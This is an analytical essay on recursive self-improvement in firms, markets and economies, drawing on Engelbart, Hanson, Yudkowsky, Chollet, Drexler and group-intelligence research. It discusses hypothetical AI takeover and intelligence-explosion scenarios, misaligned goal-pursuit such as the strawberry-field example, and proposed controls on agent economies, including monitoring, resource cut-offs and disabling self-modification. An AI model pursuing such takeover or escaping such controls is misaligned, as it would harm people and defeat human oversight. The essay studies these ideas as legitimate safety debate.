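Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, tried to build an organisation that improves its own way of improving. *Learnings from a life's work*, by his daughter Christina Engelbart (2011), traces his programme to 1951, when he began to think about how people would cope with increasingly complex and urgent problems. He published the plan in 1962 as *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a phrase he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He wanted to change a whole way of working rather than offer what he called "isolated clever tricks".

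Like Benthall, Engelbart counted the tools as part of the thinker. The blog article *H-LAM/T* explains his abbreviation for a human together with language, artefacts, methods and the training to use them. Before he had a suitable computer, his own artefacts included index cards with notched edges.

Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three levels. Level A is its ordinary work, such as making cars. Level B improves level A, for example by rearranging the assembly line. Level C improves level B, for example by finding a faster way to test such changes and spread the ones that succeed.

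Suppose level B raises a firm's productivity by 5 per cent a year. After 20 years, productivity is 2.7 times its starting level. If a level C project makes level B 10 per cent more effective once, at the start, productivity grows by 5.5 per cent a year and reaches 2.9 times its starting level. If level C makes level B another 10 per cent more effective *every* year, the yearly gain rises from 5 per cent to 5.5, then 6.05, and so on, and productivity reaches 14 times its starting level after 20 years.

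| What level C does | Yearly gain in year 20 | Productivity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2.7 times |
| Improves level B once | 5.5% | 2.9 times |
| Improves level B every year | 31% | 14 times |

If the firm achieved the results in the last row without extra staff, money or equipment, its acceleration would be self-sustaining. That would require a level C that keeps producing gains of about the same size, and a firm that has already found a good way to test changes may struggle to find a 10 per cent better one every year.

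Engelbart's team developed computer tools and used them to develop better ones. In 1968, he demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s, he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998), written after one of his lectures that year, found that everyday computing closely resembled what he had demonstrated but had missed his main aim.

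### Could Engelbart have taken over the world?

In November 2008, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It spends millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement and keeps the best results secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. He thinks such loops are common and contribute to ordinary growth, but usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

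Engelbart was the closest real example of UberTool that Hanson knew of. He realised very early that computer tools would be unusually good at improving each other, foresaw what many of them would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet his team displaced almost nobody, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive even at making tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen a modern computer, because he thinks good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. He then asked Yudkowsky why a small team of AI minds should be able to take over the world if UberTool could not.

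Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would have failed, but he thought this was because Engelbart's tools didn't help with most of the thinking. He compared them to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If programmers run the compiler on its own code, it might become 50 per cent faster. But the faster version makes the same changes as the old one, only sooner, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Similarly, a word processor makes it easier to move text around, but it doesn't help the writer think of a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort the typewriter wastes, an expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent.

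His other reason applies to almost any company. A firm gets most of its technology from outside, as Engelbart did with his chips and electricity, and improving its own research doesn't speed up the work of its suppliers. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its research speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky imagines a first gain of 50 per cent that leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. These compound to about 67 per cent, which is a lot for one company but far too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many people.

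Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrative, and he admits that he inferred a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. Hanson doubted that modern computers had made office workers only 10 per cent more productive, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's own architecture should count as recursive, since many important innovations open up something new for people to improve. Yudkowsky answered that even a large gain in productivity matters here only if it leads to tools that produce further gains. That is the right test, but he had no data on whether computers meet it.

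Engelbart may have failed because his team lacked a large community of users, which an isolated AI would probably lack too. He may instead have failed because the team had no way to improve the thinking itself, in which case an AI might succeed. The case is weak evidence for either side because his funding ran out, and nobody knows what another twenty years of it would have produced.

But the two men agree that a single firm is a poor candidate for an explosion, which weakens Benthall's argument in its simplest form. His smart organisation can buy better computers every year, but most of the improvement comes from chip makers and other software companies. One reader of the debate replied that Engelbart's plan had succeeded on a much larger scale, because engineers couldn't design the next generation of chips without computers that run on the current one. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that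 "computer mice did take over the world", but added that they did so slowly, as part of normal economic growth.

### Nothing new, or already dangerous

Benthall says in the title of his post that he isn't worried about the singularity, but he ends the post by saying that people should worry about any smart organisation whose motives are so unlike human ones that it is "mean". The idea that organisations are already superhuman and improving themselves can support either attitude.

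One can argue that self-improving machines are nothing new to fear, because organisations have been improving themselves for centuries without an explosion. This follows only if machines would improve at roughly the same speed and run into the same limits. Benthall shows that organisations and imagined machines have some features in common, but he gives no reason to think that they would improve at similar speeds.

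In the comments on *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post by Phil Goetz ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one reader wrote that corporations cannot "FOOM", the forum's word for a sudden takeoff. Another replied that companies do change how they change. This reader argued that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s, with modern methods but only 1950s technology, would quickly outmanoeuvre its competitors, and that the same would hold for any fifty-year gap since the Middle Ages. The reader considered a ten-year round of improvement fast.

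The time-travelling company is a thought experiment with no evidence behind it, though it's plausible that business methods have improved. But the company would have learned many of those methods from competitors, consultants and universities, so its advantage wouldn't show that companies improve themselves. Ten years is also a long time for one round of improvement. In Chalmers's example of 10 per cent gains, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds, which would be 490 years at ten years a round.

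Goetz's own post is closer to the view that organisations are the danger, at least in its title. He describes corporations as AI systems with people as components, good at passing information down a hierarchy and bad at passing it up. He argues that their values have turned out much like human ones, including loyalty, status and power. He thinks Apple didn't simply take over its employees' goals, because an employee wants money for himself while Apple pursues money for Apple. He suggests that competition produces such values in any sufficiently intelligent system.

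A reader offered the simpler explanation that Apple's money belongs to its shareholders, who are people and want more of it. Goetz's evidence can't rule this out, because every corporation he could study has people in it. He also conceded that he used the term UFAI "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy". But he wrote that if corporations had developed human-like values on their own, we would expect them to treat people the way people treat cattle.

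Yudkowsky thought that calling corporations unfriendly superintelligences was politically selective, because people who do so seldom say the same of governments or religions. He also complained that the comparison draws effort away from a neglected risk towards causes that already have millions of supporters. This is a fair criticism of some of those people, but it isn't evidence about whether corporations are dangerous.

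In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross rejected the singularity as a religious story but called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that whatever a company makes, it needs revenue to avoid going bust or being taken over by a larger one. Companies that survive therefore pursue revenue, sometimes by making better products and sometimes by lobbying for laws that favour them. His main example was the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance. A reader in the MetaFilter discussion *Dude you broke the future* replied that companies, unlike a paperclip maximiser, adapt to feedback from society. Companies do adapt, but one that changes its behaviour when sales fall may be changing only its methods and still pursuing revenue.

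In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. Chiang finds it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the ability to ask this insight, and says that corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward their managers for using it. In his view, technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they have run their own companies that way. Boing Boing (2017), writing about Stross's talk, likewise described these fears as a projection of the businesses that the billionaires nominally command.

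The explanation may be right about the billionaires, but something people fear for bad reasons can still be dangerous. Readers in another MetaFilter discussion, *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), found two further problems. An AI that wanted only strawberries could reflect and still conclude that it should cover the Earth with them, because insight would restrain it only if it also wanted something else. Another reader agreed that corporations resemble unfriendly AI, but thought more powerful systems could make our problems worse.

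Stross and Chiang's claim that corporations are harmful rests on how much power companies have and what they use it for, so it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. They dismiss an intelligence explosion in machines on separate grounds. Stross compares the idea to Christianity and says he sees little sign of human-like AI. Chiang notes in his essay that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, were no use for getting a robot to cook eggs. These are points about the technology of 2017. Chiang addressed the explosion itself in a later essay for the New Yorker, and the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as finding it less plausible the more he examined its assumptions.

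*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns against confusing the two. It treats the overconfidence of AI models as a problem with the technology, and who pays for their energy as a question of incentives. It is similarly useful to separate what a company pursues from how fast it can improve. If companies already do harm at their present speed, their centuries of existence do not show that a system with similar goals would be safe if it improved much faster.

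## The case that the whole economy is what improves itself

A self-improvement loop that is too weak to matter inside one company can be strong across a whole economy. A company that gets nearly all its technology from outside gains almost nothing from improving its own research. But if a hundred such companies supply all of one another's technology, and every one of them makes its research 50 per cent more productive, each progresses 50 per cent faster because its suppliers have improved too.

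In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, and argues that the boundary people draw around a system affects how well they understand what it can do. In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, the constant k covers everything outside that boundary. For a chip designer, k includes its suppliers' machines, its customers' money and the schools that trained its engineers. For the world economy, nearly all of these are inside the boundary, so k contains little besides sunlight, land and ores.

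Treating the whole economy as the system makes a self-improvement loop easy to find but makes growth harder to interpret, because a growing population counts as part of the system. An economy can double its output by doubling its people and equipment without getting better at anything.

### Improvement without a designer

Much of what an economy does is unplanned. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained part of the reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A lot of useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. No central planner could collect it all in time to use it, but prices still let people act on it.

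In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, so everyone who buys it has a reason to use less. Some buyers switch to a substitute, whose price then rises as well, and the effect spreads to people who have never bought tin. Hardly any of them know what caused the change, but they can adjust to it without knowing.

Besides using knowledge that people already have, a market helps to produce new knowledge through profits and competition. Suppose every maker of a machine part spends $10 making each one and sells it for $11. One firm finds a method that costs $8. It can cut its price to $10.50, take customers from its rivals and still earn $2.50 on each part, which can pay for more research. The rivals have to copy the method, find a better one or leave the business. Once several have copied it, the price falls to perhaps $9,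 and most of the gain goes to the buyers.

The process becomes recursive when the buyers also make improvements. A cheaper part may go into a laboratory instrument, which another firm uses to develop a better material for the part. In Engelbart's terms, firms buy and sell the means for level B work, so one firm's ordinary product can improve another firm's research.

Competition removes unprofitable methods, which aren't always worse. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may outlast a cleaner rival. Firms also spend too little on ideas that others can easily copy, which is one reason governments pay for basic research. Even a well-functioning market therefore depends on non-market institutions.

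The same is true of its rules. Traders write some of them, as when a stock exchange decides which companies to list. Legislatures and courts write most of the rest, including the law on property, patents and bankruptcy, and a legislature doesn't go out of business for passing a bad patent law. The unit that can improve its own rules is therefore a whole society, including its government.

Societies compete too, and often copy rules that seem to work elsewhere. But there are only about 200 countries, and most rarely change their main institutions, so they run far fewer trials than firms do. Hanson, who has argued most persistently for looking at the whole economy, now doubts that this process works well. In the post *Directed Culture Trials*, he warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". If he is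 right, the economy depends on societies to improve its rules, but they are the part of the system that improves least reliably.

### Many small innovations

When discussing Engelbart in his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that good tools depend on thousands of small insights. This is also his main reason for doubting that one AI project could leave all the others behind.

Suppose AI capability doubles through 1,000 equal innovations, and one project makes ten of them. If it keeps those ten secret but can buy or copy everyone else's, it ends up only 0.7 per cent ahead. If the others also withhold their innovations from it, they nearly double their capability while the secretive project improves by only 0.7 per cent. If the doubling had come from a single insight, the project that found it would be twice as capable as everyone else.

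Even if each innovation gives only a small lead, that lead can become large if the projects later stop trading improvements, though only after enormous growth. If the growth exponent, p, is 1, a lead of 0.7 per cent stays at 0.7 per cent. If p is 1.5, it widens to 7 per cent by the time the leader has reached 100 times the starting level, and to 81 per cent at 10,000 times. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if p is at or below 1 or if improvements keep spreading.

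Hanson applies the same reasoning to cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He cites an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. A fivefold rise in four years suggests that the estimate is rough, but his argument requires only that the value be very large. He attributes that value mainly to organisation, since people pay to be near the others they expect to find there.

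He then imagines brilliant theorists who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a city so efficient that everybody pays to move there, spend the trillions on better theories and designs, and finally build a war machine and enslave the rest of us. The joke contains a real feedback loop, because improving one part of a city makes the city more attractive, which raises the gain from improving the other parts.

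Hanson writes that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get many details right, and no single theory supplies those details. Each change also has a cost. Building a new city might avoid some of these costs, but the builders would have to know in advance which changes were good. He thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could safely redesign a whole mind at once.

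In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson makes a similar joke about a grand theory of how to be better. Anyone who had one could use it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and would soon rule the world. The idea sounds silly because "better" covers a huge number of separate improvements, and Hanson suspects that "intelligence" does too.

Large AI systems resemble cities in that nobody fully understands how they work, but small programs are much easier to experiment on. A programmer can copy one, change it and find out the same day whether it works better, or start again from scratch, which nobody can do with a city. When trials are quick and easy to repeat, a designer needs to know less in advance. The largest AI models are in between, because developers can test ideas on small versions, but training a full-sized one takes so much computing that a failure is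 expensive.

Even if the analogy held completely, it would show only that improvement comes in small pieces, and enough automated researchers might find them very quickly. Hanson himself expects much faster growth, though not from one project alone.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued more broadly in a 2017 essay that civilisation already improves itself recursively, that it does so at a roughly steady pace, and that better artificial brains won't change this. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay and answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

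Chollet first argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and probably a language of fewer than 5,000 words. He thinks most human problem-solving happens in books, computers and institutions, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

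Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other means. Tools have changed a great deal, while human intelligence, they note, has changed little. But an AI could use the same books, computers and laboratories, so the distinction doesn't by itself show that its progress would be slow.

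Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he sees no reason it must need much. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Its design was simpler than that of its predecessor, which had started from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero's success also counts against Hanson's doubt about starting from scratch.

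The example is strong for problems that fit inside a computer. A computer can simulate all of Go, and the rules determine who has won. But a new drug or chip factory needs trials in the physical world, which can take years.

Chollet also argues that if intelligence mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and they generally don't. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain design. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, because variation within a narrow range is weak evidence about what lies outside it.

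Chollet claims that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI over a long period, and that no single AI will then be able to create something greater than itself, just as no single person can. Yudkowsky thinks this claim depends on a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Deep Blue broke that rule in chess. But we can't tell from one exception whether designing AI is more like chess, which a machine can play alone, or more like making computers, which takes thousands of suppliers.

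Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might then speed up by a factor of only 50. If thinking and waiting happen one after the other, this implies that about 2 per cent of today's research time goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten. If the share were 20 per cent, progress would be only five times as fast as today. Much of his case depends on the share being as low as 2 per cent, but he gives no evidence that it is.

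Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about the historical record. Chollet argues that recursively improving systems tend to progress linearly or along an S-shaped curve that levels off. Yudkowsky calls this "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." He broadly agrees, however, that recent progress in science has been linear, and he blames human bureaucracies for it.

Part of this disagreement is about units. Suppose researchers make one important discovery a year, and each discovery raises economic output by 2 per cent. Total discoveries then grow linearly, while output grows exponentially, doubling every 35 years. GDP is a counterexample to Chollet's more general statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, although exponential growth isn't an explosion either.

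Yudkowsky's most important reply is that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. He accepts that civilisation contains one, but so does a nuclear weapon, whose loop runs far faster than an economy's. The existence of slow loops therefore gives little reassurance about a fast one, though it also gives no evidence that a fast one is possible.

In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet called recursive improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that science consumes exponentially more resources to produce linear progress. He blamed this on "exponential friction". As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn, researchers spend more time keeping up with each other, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. When people remove one bottleneck, another takes its place. He added that this was his intuition and that he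 wasn't trying to prove anything.

In the growth equation, linear progress with fixed outside inputs corresponds to p = 0. Chollet's claim is more pessimistic, because he says the inputs have grown exponentially, which would put p below 0. But he also suggests that resources adjust to keep progress linear, because that is what researchers expect. If investment falls, easy discoveries are left over and somebody steps in to make them. This weakens his case, because if progress is linear partly due to how much effort people choose to make, a sudden supply of cheap artificial researchers could push it above the linear trend.

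In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes another statement by Chollet, which describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Towell accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the statement is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it limits only how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. A machine at that limit could still think faster than people, have more experience or run as many copies of itself.

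### Fast, but shared

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report on what he calls Comprehensive AI Services that AI could improve AI very quickly without any machine improving itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as being that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from a single agent.

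In Drexler's account, a service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a chip design. Developing AI can be divided into such tasks. One service proposes a design for a new model, others prepare the data and train the model, and another tests it. If the new model is a better tester, it joins the other services and helps develop the next one. None of the services rewrites itself, just as no machine tool in a factory makes itself, and none needs a goal beyond its task. The process therefore has the feedback loop Good described without needing his ultraintelligent machine.

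One difficulty with Drexler's picture is that customers may prefer a single system that can carry out a long project on its own, and AI companies now sell agents for this purpose. One general model can also supply many services, from translation to programming. Its developer can improve all of them by retraining it, which gives a single company more influence over the loop than Drexler suggests.

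Tomašev and Franklin, of Google DeepMind, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report. It has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trends, and then it combines the results. The group can produce the report although no member could do so alone.

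Their economic argument resembles Hayek's. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and specialists emerge to serve particular needs. Prices and incentives coordinate agents with different information. They say general intelligence would be a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents.

The argument depends partly on single agents continuing to have gaps in their skills. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. METR, which measures AI capabilities, has since put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As single models fill these gaps, customers have less need of a patchwork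 of agents for its range of skills, though they may still want one because it is cheaper.

A patchwork AGI wouldn't necessarily improve itself. A group of agents that writes excellent financial reports may do nothing to make the next group better. The paper treats recursion mainly as the risk that a sudden gain in collective ability speeds up further gains. A better "orchestrator", the agent that assigns tasks to the others, could cause such a gain without any change to the agents it manages.

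Unlike the rules of an ordinary economy, the rules of this market could be designed from the start. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting communication between groups of agents, and monitoring agents to cut off the resources of any that create new ones too quickly. In an emergency, overseers could disable tools for self-modification. The researchers think regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one large system. These controls work only while the agents stay inside the market, but the researchers concede that agents must affect the world outside it to be useful.

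Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, claim that earlier leaps in intelligence were collective. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy preserved knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system didn't understand its role in the economy, so they regard the system as more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

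This history is selective. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but they have no writing or law, so individual brains must matter too. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" for the appearance of a new kind of social unit, even if it takes thousands of years, as the spread of writing did. When they say the explosion is already here, they aren't claiming that growth will accelerate, and their examples are compatible with any value of p.

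As evidence from AI, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 internally produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that encouraging this makes the models more accurate. This supports the idea that good reasoning resembles a conversation, but it is weak evidence that progress will be widely shared, because all the points of view belong to a single model, which one laboratory can retrain.

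Hayek's traders are useful to each other because they know different things, but AI agents may be much more alike. Salvaggio points out that today's agents often run as many instances of the same trained model, and he argues that recursion without varied input becomes like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies, which can exchange information quickly and are less likely to have conflicting aims. These points can both be true, since copies may cooperate easily and still have few new ideas to offer each other.

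### Who buys the improvements

A market also needs a way to tell improvements from other changes. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." In an ordinary market, the signal is whether somebody pays. If AI systems take over the buying as well as the making, that signal may no longer reflect what people want.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. Each replacement makes sense as a way to increase profit. An automated fund then buys the company, which sells its batteries to other automated companies. In a simpler version, one firm makes mining robots from steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely even if no person wanted either product.

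Such a loop grows only if its multiplication factor is above 1, that is, if each robot mines enough iron for more than one new robot before it wears out. Even then the loop doesn't improve itself, since the hundredth robot is no better than the first. To improve it, the firms would have to spend part of their output on designing better robots.

Alexander doubts that an economy without human customers would arise except by accident, because companies start out serving people, or serving other companies that do. He also thinks superintelligence will probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone has time to build an economy around it.

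### Whether the rest of the economy can keep up

Chollet and Drexler both place the self-improvement loop in a larger system but disagree about how AI affects the bottlenecks. Chollet expects that if a fifth of research time goes on waiting for experiments, those experiments will limit overall progress, however clever the researchers become. In Drexler's model, AI services can develop new services to run the experiments and build the equipment. Growth then depends on whether such services appear faster than the remaining work gets harder. Neither Evans and colleagues nor Tomašev and colleagues estimate whether they would.

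Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about the number of agents. His argument applies to a well-coordinated group as much as to a single machine, and the growth equation gives a laboratory and a market the same curve if they have the same k and p. But the number of agents matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that they will compete with or restrain each other.

As with Yudkowsky's local and distributed explosions, much depends on how easily improvements spread. For the economy to take off as a whole, adoption has to keep pace with invention. Tomašev and colleagues expect the spread of AI agents to depend on how cheaply businesses can adopt them, and they cite electricity and computers, which at first held measured productivity down while firms reorganised. If a laboratory can improve its systems in months and other firms need years to use those improvements, the laboratory could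 complete many rounds of improvement before the economy completes one. Cheap, standard ways of connecting agents would shorten the delay and make a shared process more likely.

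## Whether groups outperform individuals in the way the argument needs

A company can grow more wheat than any farmer without getting better at reorganising itself. Good's argument requires superiority at one job, designing something that will be better at designing. Most organisations don't need that skill to reach their own goals, so they can meet Benthall's standard without it. How closely firms and markets resemble Good's machine depends on what groups do better than individuals, and whether that includes research on better designers.

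### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

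AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, says corporations most resemble collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because thousands of people can each work on a part. Corporations lack speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info says they also lack quality superintelligence, and guesses that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Nobody can test this, and although the physics profession did produce the theory, it did so only through Einstein.

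Markets also get their strength from having many participants, and financial prices can react to news within seconds. Investors can bet on which company has the best design, but engineers still have to produce it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observed that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars and have an asset market design a new type of nuclear reactor.

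### Work that divides and work that doesn't

A company is well suited to designing an airliner because most of the work can be divided. Once the engineers have agreed how much each part may weigh and how the parts will join, separate teams of specialists can work on the engines, the cabin and the flight controls at the same time. But some of the work has to happen in order. The engineers can't settle the size of the wing before they know roughly what the aircraft will weigh, and the tests of one version determine what they change in the next.

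Suppose the whole design would take one engineer 1,000 years. A team can divide 990 years of this work among its members, but the other 10 years consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A staff of 990 finishes in 11 years. A staff of 9,900 needs 10.1 years, so almost nine thousand extra engineers save less than a year. If everyone thought twice as fast, and thinking were all that took time, the larger staff would finish in about five years, because faster thinking also shortens the steps that can't be divided.

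Groups can also gain from numbers by letting everybody propose an idea and keeping the best one, but the gain from each extra person falls quickly. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten ideas averages about 115, the best of 100 about 125, the best of 1,000 about 132 and the best of a million about 149. People with the same training also tend to have similar ideas, which reduces the gain. If half of the variance in quality is common to the whole group, the best of 100 averages only about 118. The group gets these gains only if somebody recognises the best idea.

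Experiments on small groups fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts lists several old ones. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems nobody solved, most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. That may be because solvers can work on separate clues, whereas every word a setter adds restricts the words that can follow. Designing a machine is more like setting a crossword, although one experiment from 1938 is weak evidence.

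### Kasparov against the World

Chess requires both kinds of work. Different people can examine different moves, but each of them has to follow a long line of replies in which one oversight ruins everything after it. Microsoft let anyone with an internet connection join the World Team, which had to do both kinds of work in its 1999 game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky cited the team's loss as evidence that large numbers add little.

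*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the World chose its moves. The game was played at one move a day. Four coaches aged between 14 and 19 each recommended a move, anyone could vote, and the move with the most votes won. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people did most of the respected analysis.

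One coach, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with people on the bulletin board. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, she built a public tree of possible moves and replies, so they could see which lines others had already refuted and stop wasting time on them. Two of the other coaches had higher ratings, but from move 10 to move 50 the World played her recommendation every time. Her suggestion at move 10 was new to chess, and Kasparov called it a great move.

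The team's coordination weakened in the endgame. At move 51 an inferior move narrowly beat the one favoured on the bulletin board, and some people claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft denied that this was possible, so team member Martin Sims showed that he could supply 5 per cent of the votes for a bad move by himself. At move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the World chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

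By then the game was already lost in theory. Marko and Haworth trace the loss to move 54, when the World pushed a pawn instead of moving its queen to the centre. Another coach, Etienne Bacrot, had recommended the queen move, which would have saved the game, but Krush and the bulletin board preferred the pawn move. So the decisive mistake came from the team's best analysts, who didn't recognise the right move when it was suggested.

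Nielsen thinks the World played far better than any of its members could have alone, and credits the way Krush combined their ideas. An earlier internet team without this kind of coordination had lost badly to former champion Anatoly Karpov. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay was less impressed because, with a day for each move, Kasparov lost much of his advantage in calculating quickly and remembering openings. The commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together against Kasparov, and thought the thousands of other voters did little harm only because they scattered their bad votes over many moves.

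Both men could be right, because a team can outperform its members even if most of the benefit comes from a few dozen of them. But Kasparov's play doesn't clearly show what an individual can do alone, because he had assistants and a chess program and could see the bulletin board.

A larger crowd did better in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, written for the site that organised the match, that the World drew with the top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, in 32 moves. The game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen said the World had played "very, very sound chess", though not the most enterprising kind. Neither crowd beat its opponent, whereas a single program, Deep Blue, had beaten Kasparov in 1997.

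### How well groups use what they have

Some psychologists think that groups, like individuals, have a general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 192 groups of three to five people a range of tasks, such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that, in this study, a single factor accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in performance and correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with the average intelligence of the members. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took equal turns in conversation.

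If this is right, it weakens Yudkowsky's argument about brains that nobody can edit, because an organisation can improve its thinking by changing how its members talk to each other, without changing their brains.

A 2014 replication, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found a similar factor in groups that met in person and in groups that communicated only by text. Critics doubt that the factor is separate from the members' intelligence. *High-performing teams* cites Bates and Gupta, who found that individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, equivalent to about 7 per cent of the variation. The studies controlled for individual intelligence in only 366 of those groups.

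The largest analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found a robust general factor. The way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. Woolley was one of the researchers, so this isn't an independent check, and the dispute is still open.

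Even if Woolley's side were clearly right, we would learn little about Good's argument, because the studies compare groups with other groups and so can't show that a group surpasses its best member. In Woolley's experiments, the task closest to Good's was an architectural design problem, where the factor's correlation with performance was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for a game of checkers.

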